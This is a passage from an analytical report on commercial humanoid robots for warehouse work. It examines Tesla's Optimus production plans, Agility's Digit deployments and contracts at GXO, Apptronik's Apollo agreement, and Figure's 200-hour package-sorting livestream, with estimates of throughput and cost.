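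Musk told investors the same day that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the line, but that reaching its full rate would take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). The full rate is about 20,000 robots a week. One reason for the delay is that Tesla is still changing parts of the design, and each change can mean altering tools already in place.

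Another reason is that so many things can hold up a robot that even a nearly complete line can turn out very few. Musk put the number of things at 10,000 and said that production will "move as fast as the slowest, least likely of the 10,000" (quoted in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, Stanciuc, 2026). If each of 10,000 parts and steps had a 99.99% chance of being right on a given day, the chance that all of them were right would be only 37%.

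克雷西 (2026) calculates in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* that a million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, about six times what the world now makes. A harmonic reducer is a compact gearbox in which a thin toothed ring flexes as it turns, giving a high gear ratio with very little play. On those figures, the world's entire current output would be enough for fewer than 170,000 robots a year.

A shareholder raised this problem at Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December. Musk replied that Tesla was inventing new ways to make the gears, but he named no suppliers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026) adds that Musk said some of the new methods were more than ten times as efficient as existing ones and accurate to within thousandths of a millimetre. If he is right, Tesla can get round the shortage, but it would still have to show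 that the gears last.

Tesla has a reasonable argument for patience. Musk wrote in January 2026 that output of any new product follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first and then quickly once the worst bottlenecks have gone. The more new parts and steps there are, the longer the slow stage lasts, and nearly everything in Optimus is new. On this account, Tesla should make only a small number of robots in 2026, so low output doesn't by itself count against the company. A shortage of suppliers is also unsurprising, because Tesla makes almost all of the line's equipment itself, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

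Tesla has also gotten through that slow stage before. In 2017 it aimed to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December, and it reached that rate about half a year late, in the summer of 2018, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts. In the third quarter of 2026 Tesla built 464,391 vehicles, and none of the humanoid start-ups has manufactured anything on that scale.

The Model 3 is good evidence that Tesla can build complicated machines in quantity, but weaker evidence that Optimus will succeed as a product. Nobody doubted that a Model 3 would be useful, so Tesla only had to make enough of them. Tesla is now installing a line to build a million Optimus robots a year before it has shown that one can do a job reliably.

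Musk said in January 2025 that an Optimus would cost less than $20,000 to build once Tesla was making a million a year. In December 2026 the company indicated that the cost was approaching what it expects to pay to build a Cybercab, 凤凰网科技 reports. Tesla has not published the Cybercab's expected production cost, but it opened orders at $29,990. If it intends to make a profit at that price, it must expect the robot to cost less than $30,000 to build. Customers can't learn much from either figure yet, because Tesla has set no price for Optimus and a cheap robot that needs frequent repairs can be expensive to run.

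At the December meeting Musk also forecast that Optimus would eventually supply about 80% of Tesla's revenue, the Cybercab 15% and everything else 5%. Tesla took in $28 billion in the third quarter, nearly all of it from businesses in that last category. If those businesses stayed the same size, Optimus would have to bring in around $1.8 trillion a year to reach its share. At $30,000 each, that is 60 million robots a year, or the full output of sixty lines like the one at Fremont. Subscriptions could reduce the number, but the forecast is still a hope about the distant future and isn't evidence of what Optimus can do in a warehouse in 2028.

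### Getting them to work

On the October call, Musk said Tesla still had to solve Optimus's AI, electromechanical design, and reliability (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). An Optimus engineer on the call named the hand as one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said the reliability of the custom gears was still a concern. Musk agreed about the hand. The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and they can't heal as skin does.

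Musk said that Tesla had to make sure the robot did not wear out after a month of use. Pei's figures suggest that a warehouse robot would use up a hand's rated life in a similar time, one to two months. Replacing hands that often would overwhelm Tesla's factory as well as its customers. If a million robots were in service and each wore out both hands every month, Tesla would have to make 24 million replacement hands a year, twelve times the number needed for a million new robots.

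The AI's problems stem partly from a shortage of data. Millions of Tesla cars send back recordings that help train the company's driving software, but no such fleet of robots exists. Musk plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in what he calls an Optimus Academy. He compared the process to raising a child, who starts out wobbly and learns by playing.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said the robots would first learn by watching people. According to 易, they would learn from factory staff at work, demonstrations by a dedicated team, and internet videos. Stanciuc cites a Business Insider report that trainers at Fremont wear helmets with cameras to record tasks. The robots would then practise by reinforcement learning, in simulation and in the real world. Elluswamy calls this self-play, a term from programs that learn board games by playing against themselves.

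The plan resembles Physical Intelligence's practice runs, but on a much larger scale. If 10,000 robots each practised for 16 hours a day and made an attempt every two minutes, they would make 4.8 million attempts a day. Tesla can probably afford the plan, since even at $100,000 each, 20,000 robots would cost $2 billion, a tenth of the capital spending it planned for 2026.

But variety matters more than volume, as Lin and colleagues found, so Tesla will have to keep changing what is in front of the robots. Tesla also needs an automated way to judge whether each attempt succeeded, because people can't watch 4.8 million a day. This is harder than scoring a board game, because no rule determines whether a robot has packed a box well enough. However, the Academy would give Tesla a durability test on thousands of hands and gearboxes at once, which no rival has.

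Tesla needs to train robots at the Academy before it can sell them, so the first 10,000 or more will probably be used for practice. The production line would take about a week to build that many at its full rate, but at the rates likely in the coming months, they could take up much of 2027's output. If Tesla announced late next year that it had built 15,000 robots, that would be good evidence that it can manufacture them, but it is possible that none of them would have a job.

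Tesla designs its own chips, which is an advantage for a robot that has to react quickly without waiting for a remote computer. It plans to put its next chip, the AI5, in Optimus around April 2027, and expects to make the chip in volume in the second quarter. The AI5 has roughly ten times the computing power of the current AI4. Tesla could use that power to run a larger network on the robot, or to run the same network more often so that it detects a slipping object sooner.

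It is less clear that computing power holds Optimus back. In December Musk said that software on AI4 was running about ten times as efficiently as in early 2025 and had not reached the chip's limit, according to 财联社. He was answering a question about upgrading trucks, but if AI4 still has spare capacity, a new chip alone will not fix the AI architecture that he described as unfinished in October. A better chip would not solve the problem of worn fingers either. Chips may limit how many robots Tesla can build more than what the robots can do, because Musk doubts that today's suppliers can make enough for the number he wants. Tesla's answer is its own chip factory, the Terafab, which it does not expect to produce in volume until late 2028.

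### What Tesla has shown of warehouse work

Tesla has published a few videos of Optimus doing tasks that resemble warehouse jobs. In one from May 2024, it picks up battery cells and puts them into the slots of a tray. In another, from October 2024, a robot carries a loaded battery tray weighing 11 kilograms. A video from May 2025 consists mostly of household chores but includes moving a car part onto a trolley.

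All of these are edited films by Tesla, the weakest of the five levels of evidence. Battery cells also suit a robot because they are rigid and identical, and a tray holds them in fixed positions. The task is more like moving totes than finding one pair of socks in a mixed bin. Tesla has not shown Optimus unloading a truck of assorted cartons, picking orders from shelves or building a mixed pallet through a working shift. 胡 observes that Tesla has rarely shown Optimus handling objects at all since it unveiled the prototype.

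The videos give no figures for items per hour, errors, interventions or total hours worked. Neither do reports of Tesla's investor calls and annual meeting in 2026, although the investor's question in January invited Musk to provide some. Tesla may well have these figures. Because it runs its own factories, it can test a robot quickly at a real workstation without first persuading a customer, but this also means that no independent customer has seen the robot work and can report how well it did.

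In October, Musk promised that within a month or two Tesla would release a video of Optimus doing things that nobody had programmed in advance. He argued that many humanoid demonstrations impress people but consist of scripted routines that would fail in the real world, a criticism that many roboticists share. Tesla had apparently not released the video by 5 December, when 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026) appeared. That report mentions a demonstration video only as something Tesla might release ahead of the third version of the robot, and Musk had still not set a date for the unveiling.

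The video is not yet late. If it shows Optimus sorting unfamiliar goods for an uncut hour, with its mistakes left in and a clear statement that nobody was controlling it, a warehouse manager would learn more from it than from anything Tesla has released. A two-minute compilation of new tasks would mainly show that the robot had managed each of them once.

At the annual meeting, Musk said that he expected "a very useful robot", made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, notes that Musk gave the same date in October and that he did not say how many robots he meant. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) more cautiously says that this could happen. Musk stressed to shareholders that a demonstration robot is relatively easy, and that the hard part is a robot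 that works reliably for a long time with no engineer looking after it.

Lambert presents late 2027 as a postponement of deliveries to outside customers, and it is later than 2026, when Musk had hoped to supply other companies. But it matches Musk's statement at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he planned to start selling robots by the end of 2027. The date has held for most of a year, which is unusual for Optimus. It leaves little room for setbacks, since Tesla wants to install a new chip in April, finish the hand, train the robots and solve the wear problem before then.

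Reports differ on who will get the first robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. understood Musk to say that Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year, while 凤凰网科技 reports that the robots will first do industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock, and reach homes later as output grows. The second account fits what Musk told investors in October. Moving totes on a night shift is repetitive work of this kind, but Tesla has not named a warehouse customer.

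Musk also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027, according to 易. So if everything goes to plan, a few outside companies will receive their first robots around the end of that year. They would need months of ordinary shifts to measure how many totes an Optimus moves in an hour and how often it needs human help, which makes independent figures unlikely before mid-2028.

Musk maintains that no rival is close to Tesla, and Lambert replies that the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Boston Dynamics look at least as far along. They disagree partly because they are comparing different things. Musk's claim is defensible for manufacturing, since few companies have installed anything like the Fremont line. So far it is not defensible for warehouse work, because Agility's Digit was already moving totes for a paying customer in 2024.

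## Digit and Apollo in GXO's warehouses

GXO Logistics, which began paying for Digit in 2024, runs warehouses for other firms. It has about 150,000 employees at more than 1,000 sites, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). Koetsier (2026), in *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids With Plan For Up To 1,000 Apptronik Robots*, counts more than 45 humanoid pilots at GXO, so few companies can have seen more of these machines at work. Agility's Digit is in regular use in one GXO building and should start in two more in early 2027. Apollo, made by Apptronik of Austin, Texas, is not yet in regular use at GXO, but GXO and Apptronik plan for up to 1,000 of them.

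### One tote at Flowery Branch

At Flowery Branch, Georgia, outside Atlanta, GXO fills shop and home-delivery orders for the womenswear brand Spanx. Wheeled mobile robots bring totes across the building, and Digit lifts each tote from them onto a conveyor.

Before Digit starts, engineers use Agility Arc, a cloud program for managing Digit fleets, to map the building and plan the sequence of work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), Arc coordinates the handover when a mobile robot arrives with a tote, and Digit then locates the tote, grips it, carries it to the conveyor, and sets it down. Digit keeps its balance even though the totes vary in weight. It has also stacked totes elsewhere on the floor, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025).

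The current model, Digit 4, can lift 35 pounds (16 kilograms), according to GeekWire. Agility says its robots have worked inside guarded cells that keep staff away from them, although marketing from NVIDIA, whose software Agility uses to train Digit, describes the robot as working alongside people.

The job requires little dexterity. When GXO (2023) announced its first test, it described Digit as designed to pick goods, but at Flowery Branch the robot handles only the containers. It also works between two machines, where a purpose-built arm or a mobile robot with powered rollers on top might do just as well. Digit's advantage is that it fits in with the mobile robots and conveyor already there, and can switch to stacking when it isn't needed at the conveyor.

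### From one pilot to three sites

GXO announced the pilot on 6 December 2023. On 27 June 2024 it signed a multi-year robots-as-a-service contract, which GXO (2024) called the industry's first formal commercial deployment of humanoid robots. Robotics 24/7's *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics* reported that a "small fleet" was already moving totes by then, though neither company said how many robots it included. The fleet can't have been large, because Fortune (2024) reported a few weeks later that Agility had only a handful of Digits available.

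On 26 October 2026, GXO said it would put Digit into two more of its warehouses, in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*). The robots should arrive in early 2027 to help with online orders and routine handling. GXO will start with Digit 4 and switch to Digit 5 once Agility has it on general sale. The companies have not disclosed how many robots will go to the new sites, what GXO will pay, what it expects to save or what will happen to jobs (EconoTimes, 2026, *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027*).

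GXO took almost three years to get from a first pilot to a second site. (Koetsier dates the pilot to 2025 in a separate article on the expansion, which makes the rollout look much quicker than it was.) The 2024 contract allowed GXO to add robots at Flowery Branch as demand grew, but Agility's slides from October 2026 still list three robots for GXO. Digit may not have been good enough to justify a fourth, or three robots may be able to handle every tote that reaches that conveyor.

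### What Agility and GXO have counted

Agility's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 5 November 2026, after it merged with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a shell company that had raised money to buy a private business. To list this way, Agility had to file its accounts and the terms of its main contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so outsiders know more about it than about Figure or Apptronik. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) compares these filings with what Agility and its customers have announced.

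| Figure | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 totes moved | Agility, November 2025; repeated by GXO, October 2026 | Flowery Branch |
| Three robots | Agility's investor slides, October 2026 | GXO |
| About 98% accuracy "while on-task" | Agility's investor documents, 2026 | GXO |
| More than 65,000 operating hours | Agility, June 2026 and later | All customers |
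| Nine committed facilities | Agility's prospectus, 2026 | All customers |
| $174,362 of revenue | Agility's prospectus, first half of 2026 | The whole company |

GXO has publicly confirmed only the tote count. The other figures come from Agility, but they are more reliable than a press release because Agility is legally answerable for what it tells the SEC.

The 98% figure is ambiguous. "While on-task" seems to exclude time a robot spends stopped, charging or waiting. If the figure is the share of totes that Digit moves correctly, the robot fails on 20 of every 1,000. Rivière and Denain put purpose-built picking and unloading robots above 99%, and those machines have a harder job, since Digit's totes are all alike. The failures matter less if Digit often recovers without help, but nobody has published how often it does.

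The 65,000 hours cover Agility's commercial work and customer programmes everywhere, so they can't be used to measure its work at GXO. Agility was giving the same total, "more than 65,000", in both June and November, so it was probably well out of date by the time the company listed.

Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, writes that Agility has deployed Digit at nine customer sites, but Agility counts nine "committed" facilities. A customer can commit a facility long before a robot arrives. The company wants up to 25 committed facilities by the end of 2027.

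Agility's revenue is tiny for a company that the merger valued at $2.5 billion. It had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. In the first half of 2026 it took in $174,362, an annual rate about 80% lower than in 2025. Nexithon Technologies notes that Agility sold no robots in that half, so the money must have come from fees and other services.

### How many totes a day?

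GXO's October 2026 announcement gives the total of more than 100,000 but not the date Digit reached it. Agility had already reported the milestone as new on 20 November 2025, so the robots took about 17 months from the start of the contract. Their average rate was therefore more than 50% higher than it would be if the total were spread over the 28 months to GXO's announcement.

From the signing of the contract to that post is exactly 73 weeks. The simplest estimate assumes that:

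- the count started on 27 June 2024 and left out the pilot;
- Digit moved the 100,000th tote on or just before 20 November 2025;
- the site worked five days a week, with no holidays;
- three robots were there throughout, and all three worked every day;
- they moved totes at a steady rate from beginning to end.

That gives 365 working days, and

totes per robot per day = 100,000 ÷ (365 × 3) ≈ 91.

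Over an eight-hour day, this is 11 totes an hour, or about one every five minutes. All of the assumptions are uncertain, and the table shows the results of changing some of them.

| Assumptions | Totes a day, whole site | Per robot per day | Per robot per hour, over eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day week, three robots | 274 | 91 | 11 |
| Seven-day week, three robots | 196 | 65 | 8 |
| Five-day week, one robot working on average | 274 | 274 | 34 |
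| Slow start, with half the totes in the last 20 weeks | 500 | 167 | 21 |

Starting the count in December 2023, to include the pilot, has the same effect as assuming a seven-day week. Longer days lower the hourly rate further. GeekWire reports that Digit can work up to 20 hours a day, and a robot that worked those hours would have averaged fewer than five totes an hour.

All of these rates are low. The hypothetical worker in the first section moved 89 totes an hour, including stops and errors, and would need about 1,120 hours, or 28 weeks of ordinary shifts, to move 100,000. Even a person moving only one tote a minute would finish in under ten months, while three robots took 17 months.

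Digit's speed can't be calculated from the estimate of 91 totes a day without knowing how many hours it worked, so it may need much less than five minutes to move a tote. At one tote a minute, it would have moved all 91 in about an hour and a half and been idle or doing other work for the rest of the day. The mobile robots may have brought few totes to that conveyor. Agility's engineers may have often taken Digit off the job to test new software, which would be a sensible use of a first site. Digit may also have often stopped and waited for help.

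These cases would mean very different things to a buyer. If totes were scarce, the same robots could move several times as many in a busier building. If Agility was using the site as a laboratory, the average is a poor guide to what Digit can do now. If the robots kept stopping, adding more of them would mean adding more people to restart them. A published figure for totes per robot-hour, along with the hours of human help, would settle which case it was. Nexithon Technologies observes that no maker or customer has published such a figure, or one for availability, and suspects that vendors prefer not to have them published.

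The robots' pace after the milestone is just as unclear. At the average rate, they would have moved about 67,000 more totes by the time GXO announced its expansion, but the announcement repeated the figure of "more than 100,000." That is still true of 167,000, and the figure may have been copied from an earlier press release. But Agility was then ten days from its stock market debut, and both companies had good reason to publish a larger number if they had one. The repetition is weak evidence that the work did not speed up much in 2026.

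### Three robots or eight

The reported number of Digits at Agility's other customers can depend on who is counting. Schaeffler, a parts maker and Agility investor, uses Digits to fetch and carry bins at a plant in South Carolina. Schaeffler said in December 2025 and again in July 2026 that three Digits worked in its US plants, but Agility's October slides list eight.

Both could be right. Five more robots may have arrived between July and October, or Agility may count robots that Schaeffler has contracted for but not yet received. Toyota's contract offers some support for the second explanation. Its Canadian manufacturing arm signed a robots-as-a-service deal after a pilot, according to Nexithon Technologies, and press reports in April 2026 said seven robots were under contract and three were on their way into the plant. Seven would be an accurate count of the robots under contract, but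 three is a better guide to how much work was getting done.

Agility also lists Mercado Libre, a Latin American online retailer, among the companies now using Digit, but when Mercado Libre announced its deal for a warehouse in San Antonio, Texas, it said it was excited to test the robot. Amazon, an Agility investor since 2022, has run several pilots of Digit and will apparently resume them only with the next model. Agility also has a pilot planned for 2027 with AGCO, which makes farm machinery, and paid development programmes with three manufacturers it has not named.

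Flowery Branch is the only site where a customer has endorsed a count of completed work. Nexithon Technologies goes too far in calling it the only deployment that a customer has confirmed, since Schaeffler has twice confirmed its own deployment of three robots. Schaeffler has not said how much those robots carry.

The tote estimate also depends on Agility's count of three robots at GXO. If that count includes one that was under contract but not working, then two robots moved the totes, averaging 137 a day each.

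Taking the lower number for each customer, Agility had three robots at GXO and three at Schaeffler in the first half of 2026, and was adding three at Toyota. If all $174,362 of revenue came from these robots, each brought in between $3,200 and $4,800 a month, depending on whether Toyota's count. Crowe reports that Agility's S-4, an SEC filing, gives an illustrative fee of about $8,500 a month for Digit 5. Schaeffler may have bought its robots outright in an earlier year, which would explain part of the gap. If it didn't, early customers are paying roughly half of what Agility hopes to charge later, or less. Such a discount would be normal for an unproven machine, but it would mean that these customers haven't yet shown they will pay full price.

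### The order for 1,000 Digit 5 robots

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. It is 1.81 metres tall, weighs 129 kilograms and can lift 22.7 kilograms, over 40% more than Digit 4. Agility plans to use its interchangeable grippers for unloading pallets, tending machines and assembling kits as well as moving totes. It is also designing the robot to share a floor with people. A new battery should run for 90 minutes and recharge in nine, which would allow nearly 22 working hours a day. Digit 5's legs are more like a person's, to help it lift heavy things from low down, although Peggy Johnson had defended the current model's backward-bending knees as better for picking things up.

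Digit 4's record applies only partly to this robot, because its legs, hands, joints and batteries are new and still have to be proven.

Agility reports more than $300 million of committed orders for Digit. The SEC filings describe a single three-year robots-as-a-service contract with one customer for 1,000 robots. That works out at about $8,300 per robot per month, close to the illustrative fee. The headline value is therefore that fee multiplied by 1,000 robots and 36 months, and it assumes that all the robots arrive and stay for the full term.

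Whether they do depends on Agility. Its June announcement, carried by I-Connect007, refers to contractual milestones, and the prospectus also mentions features and specifications that the robot must have. Agility has not published the milestones. By late 2026 it had built about ten Digit 5 robots. It intends to let the first customers try the model in the first half of 2027 and to put it on general sale by the end of that year. It also plans for around 800 units in 2027, most of which would presumably go to this customer. The Salem factory has enough room, with space for up to 10,000 robots a year, but Agility has a lot to get right to increase production that much in about a year. Its earlier roadmap, as listed in Robotics Press' *Agility Robotics*, had set 2026 as the year for delivering a Digit certified to work safely among people.

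The filings also call the customer a related party, meaning that it has some tie to Agility beyond the purchase, such as a large shareholding. Agility has not named it. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* reports that the manufacturer Foxconn led a $200 million investment alongside the merger. Amazon and Schaeffler also hold stakes, but the published terms give no reason to think the customer is one of these companies rather than another.

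The contract gives the customer warrants, which are rights to buy Agility's shares at a set price, as robots go into service. If the shares do well, gains on the warrants would offset part of the fee, so the real price could be well under $8,300 a month. The warrants also give the customer a financial reason to take robots, apart from their usefulness in moving totes.

The order is conditional, so the buyer would lose only some time and perhaps some legal fees if Digit 5 fell short. The order can therefore show at most that a robot meeting the specification would be worth about $100,000 a year to this buyer. Even that conclusion is shaky, because the warrants obscure the price, and a shareholder gains when a big order raises the value of its stake just before a listing.

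There are also reasons to take the order seriously. Industrial buyers often attach conditions to new equipment, and conditions are to be expected for a machine that hardly exists yet. A related party may also know more than an outsider, perhaps having seen test results that Agility hasn't shared with anyone else. The milestones will provide good evidence once they fall due. For now, the order is best treated as a plan with a price. It will have been worth taking seriously if the customer has several hundred Digit 5 robots in service by mid-2028 and is paying the monthly fee on them.

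### Apollo and the letter of intent

GXO started testing Apollo in the same month of 2024 that it signed a deal for Digit. GXO (2024) described an early-stage programme to help Apptronik shape its prototype, and Automated Warehouse's *GXO Logistics and Apptronik test Apollo humanoid robot for warehouse use* reported that the first trials would be in a laboratory. According to Nexithon Technologies, GXO and Apptronik have since tried the robot on more than 50 warehouse tasks at Apptronik's Robot Park in Austin. *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the park as a site for collecting training data with Google DeepMind.

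One result from the tests has come out. 商傳媒, citing unnamed foreign media, reports that Apollo reached 96% of the human benchmark in tasks such as kitting (gathering a set of parts or products into one package). If the figure is accurate, Apollo nearly matched a human worker and did far better than anything published about Digit, on a harder job.

The 96% figure deserves some caution. A company with 50 tasks to choose from would naturally publicise one of the best. It is also unclear how long the tests lasted, whether anyone helped the robot, or whether the figure refers to speed while working or to output over a shift. That last distinction matters because a robot that works at 96% of a person's speed but stands idle for 30% of the shift produces only 67% as much. If Apollo achieved the result at Robot Park, on stock that Apptronik had laid out, the test was closer to a live demonstration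 than to a pilot in a customer's building.

Under their agreement of 12 November 2026, GXO and Apptronik will expand their joint trials of Apollo in working warehouses from 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The work will include moving cases and totes, packing, sorting, and picking, both where a picker goes to the shelves and where a machine brings the goods to the picker. The companies will judge each use against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If Apollo meets the targets, the companies "intend to progress" towards as many as 1,000 robots worldwide over four years, with the first in North America in late 2027. GXO would pay by subscription, as it does for Digit.

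商傳媒 and Nexithon Technologies both call the document a letter of intent, which normally records what two companies hope to do without binding either of them. On the announced terms, GXO has agreed to hold trials but not to take any particular number of robots, because "up to 1,000" sets no minimum. No price has been announced. The targets are secret, so outsiders will be able to tell whether Apollo passed only by seeing whether robots are delivered.

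This is a weaker commitment than the one behind Digit 5, which has a contract, a fixed number and a value. But GXO's motives are easier to judge, because it would be hiring robots to do its own work and nothing in the announcement suggests that it receives shares in return. The timetable is tight. Trials that begin in 2027 have to cover at least six kinds of work, satisfy GXO on safety and security, and finish early enough for robots to go into service by the end of that year. GXO seems most likely to meet the schedule by starting with a small group of robots that do only the easiest jobs.

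Even the full 1,000 would be modest for GXO, at one robot for every 150 employees, or about one per warehouse. GXO also plans to bring mobile robots for pallets, robot arms, automatic sorters and wearable scanners into its main US sites from early 2027, and it has a robots-as-a-service contract with a third humanoid maker, Reflex Robotics. Nexithon Technologies calls this a rational hedge. It will also let GXO compare three humanoids in its own warehouses. If GXO later drops one and orders more of another, outsiders will learn a good deal from that choice, even if the company never publishes any figures.

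### A repeat order from a customer that is not yet making money

When GXO announced its agreement with Apptronik, chief executive Patrick Kelleher said that humanoids' growing dexterity would make them one of the most transformative uses of AI in logistics. But he has also said that GXO has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects to be a couple of years away from one, according to Nexithon Technologies, which cites Forbes. 商傳媒 reports that he told investors much the same on an earnings call.

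Brady (2026) argues in *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need* that Digit 4 can lift and carry, but that most of the labour in a warehouse like the Spanx one goes into finding, picking and packing single items. That would explain why GXO is adding Apollo, whose trials include picking and packing, while expanding its use of Digit.

Yet GXO ordered more Digits, and a repeat order is the strongest of the five levels of evidence because the customer has seen its own records. *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* (Koetsier, 2026) makes the case well. A company doesn't take a supplier's product into new buildings if it has been unreliable in the first one. GXO also chose not to wait for Digit 5, though it knew a better robot was coming, so it must see some use in the current model. Kelleher said the robots were creating "measurable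 value".

GXO's decision to bring Digit 4 to Tennessee is good evidence that the robot does not regularly disrupt work by falling over, damaging goods or blocking the conveyor. It is also good evidence that GXO's managers think the technology is promising.

But Kelleher has said that GXO's humanoids do not pay for themselves. They can still provide "measurable value" if that value is smaller than their cost. GXO must therefore be ordering more for some other reason, and there are several good ones, all of which depend on a later robot being worth the money. GXO could learn to run humanoids before its competitors do. It could have the mapping, software links and trained staff in place when Digit 5 arrives. It could also show that it is ahead to its clients, who choose between logistics firms partly on their technology.

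The order is also small. If each new site gets three robots, as Flowery Branch has, GXO is adding six. At the full Digit 5 fee they would cost about $600,000 a year, though GXO probably pays less, judging by Agility's revenue. A company with 150,000 employees can spend that much without strong evidence that the robots will pay off. An order for 200 robots would have required someone at GXO to defend the figures to the board.

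The expansion is slightly stronger evidence than the paid deployment of 2024, but weaker than the phrase "repeat order" suggests. Kelleher's couple of years would end in late 2028. If Digit 5 and Apollo both keep to their schedules, GXO will by then have had each of them in its warehouses for about a year, and its next order will be the first it can base on the robots' financial returns.

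## Figure's 200-hour package-sorting livestream

GXO has put humanoids to work on real orders but has published little about how well they perform. Figure, by contrast, publicly livestreamed its Figure 03 robots handling packages for about 200 hours in May 2026, with a running count on the screen. The robots worked at Figure's own headquarters without a customer, so the run counts as a live demonstration, the second-weakest of the five levels of evidence. It is stronger evidence than most live demonstrations because it lasted eight days.

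### One workstation and a relay of robots

The roboticist Scott Walter argued publicly that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could work an eight-hour shift at human speed without intervention. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, responded by promising a livestream the next day, according to Glitchwire. Notebookcheck's *Simply fascinating* reports that the livestream began on 13 May at the company's headquarters in San José.

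One robot at a time stood between a chute on its left and a conveyor belt on its right. It picked up a small box or bag, found the barcode, turned the package so the barcode faced down, and pushed it onto the belt. Two more robots waited on wireless chargers behind it. When the working robot's battery ran low, it signalled for a replacement and walked off to charge, according to The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026).

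Figure says a battery lasts about four hours, but the robots often swapped out after only one hour. Timm (2026), a hobbyist who took notes while watching, suggests in *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)* that the battery may have run down faster at that pace, or that the robot may have needed to cool down. Neither can have set a firm one-hour limit, because ForkLog describes a later session in which one robot worked for more than three hours.

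Figure had planned to stop after eight hours. It kept extending the run, and the robots handled 249,560 packages in 200 hours, according to heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*.

### The pace over eight days

Over 200 hours, or 720,000 seconds, the robots placed a package every 2.89 seconds on average, or 1,248 an hour. Readings of the counter at 8, 26 and 81 hours show whether they slowed down. The eight-hour reading comes from Polymarket's *# of Packages Pushed by Figure's F.03 Robot in 8 Hours?* (2026), where people bet on the count, and the other two come from Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026).

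| Hours since the start | Packages | Average time per package |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10,250 to 10,499 | about 2.8 seconds |
| 26 | 33,137 | 2.82 seconds |
| 81 | 101,391 | 2.88 seconds |
| 200 | 249,560 | 2.89 seconds |

The robots were a few per cent faster on the first day, then held an almost constant pace for a week. This consistency is the best result of the run. The averages include every pause, reset and change of robot.

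Adcock calls this human speed, saying people take about three seconds per package. Chinese delivery firms use a higher benchmark of roughly 1,500 items an hour for their sorters, and skilled workers reach 1,800, according to KOCPC. Figure's robots worked at 83% of the benchmark and 69% of the skilled workers' rate, though the Chinese workers may not have to turn each item as the robots did.

The pace was also the combined output of three robots assigned to one workstation. Each averaged 416 packages an hour over the whole run, including its time on the charger. Two robots might be enough if they charge quickly, but a buyer would certainly need more than one.

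### The contest with an intern

On 17 May, Figure announced a ten-hour contest between its robots and an intern named Aime. Aime placed 12,924 packages and the robots 12,732. Adcock gave the averages as 2.79 seconds per package for Aime and 2.83 for the robots, and wrote that this was "the last time a human will ever win", as ProPakistani reports.

Ten hours divided by 12,924 packages is 2.79 seconds, so Aime's average counts his breaks as working time. He had a meal break and paid rest breaks, as California law requires, and the robots overtook him around the fifth hour when he went to the toilet. Reports of the contest don't give the length of the breaks. The legal minimum for a ten-hour shift is 30 minutes for a meal and two rests of ten minutes each. If Aime took exactly that, he worked for 550 minutes, and

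working pace = 550 × 60 ÷ 12,924 ≈ 2.55 seconds per package.

That is about 1,410 packages an hour, or 11% faster than the robots. For the same package total, each additional ten minutes of break would mean about 0.05 seconds less working time per package. The contest was still close, because on these assumptions he would have lost if he had spent another eight or nine minutes away from the belt.

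The robots needed no breaks because a charged one always took over. A single Figure 03, whose battery lasts four hours, could not have worked for ten hours straight. Aime was also an intern, and an experienced sorter might have won more easily.

But Aime finished with blisters and a forearm that Adcock described as "basically broken", so he probably could not have kept up that pace all week. Even if he could, he would place about 52,000 packages in a 40-hour week, while three robots working around the clock would place 210,000, or 70,000 each. A robot slower than a person can therefore place more packages in a week, if the warehouse has packages for it overnight.

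The score counted only packages placed. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test* notes that the published results leave out error rates and interventions. A contest scored this way rewards haste, so either side may have put many packages on the belt the wrong way up.

### What "zero failures" counted

Adcock said repeatedly that the run had no failures, although viewers could see the robots making mistakes. He was using "failure" to mean something like a breakdown that stops the work, so a dropped package, a temporary freeze or a robot needing repair would not count. When a robot got stuck, its software reset it automatically. When one had a hardware or software fault, it could walk away for maintenance while another took its place.

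Something like the last case may have happened on the second day, when Figure replaced a robot that viewers had named Frank with one named Rose. Timm could find no explanation for the swap. Frank may just have been due for a routine check, and Notebookcheck saw a robot with that name back at the belt about a week later.

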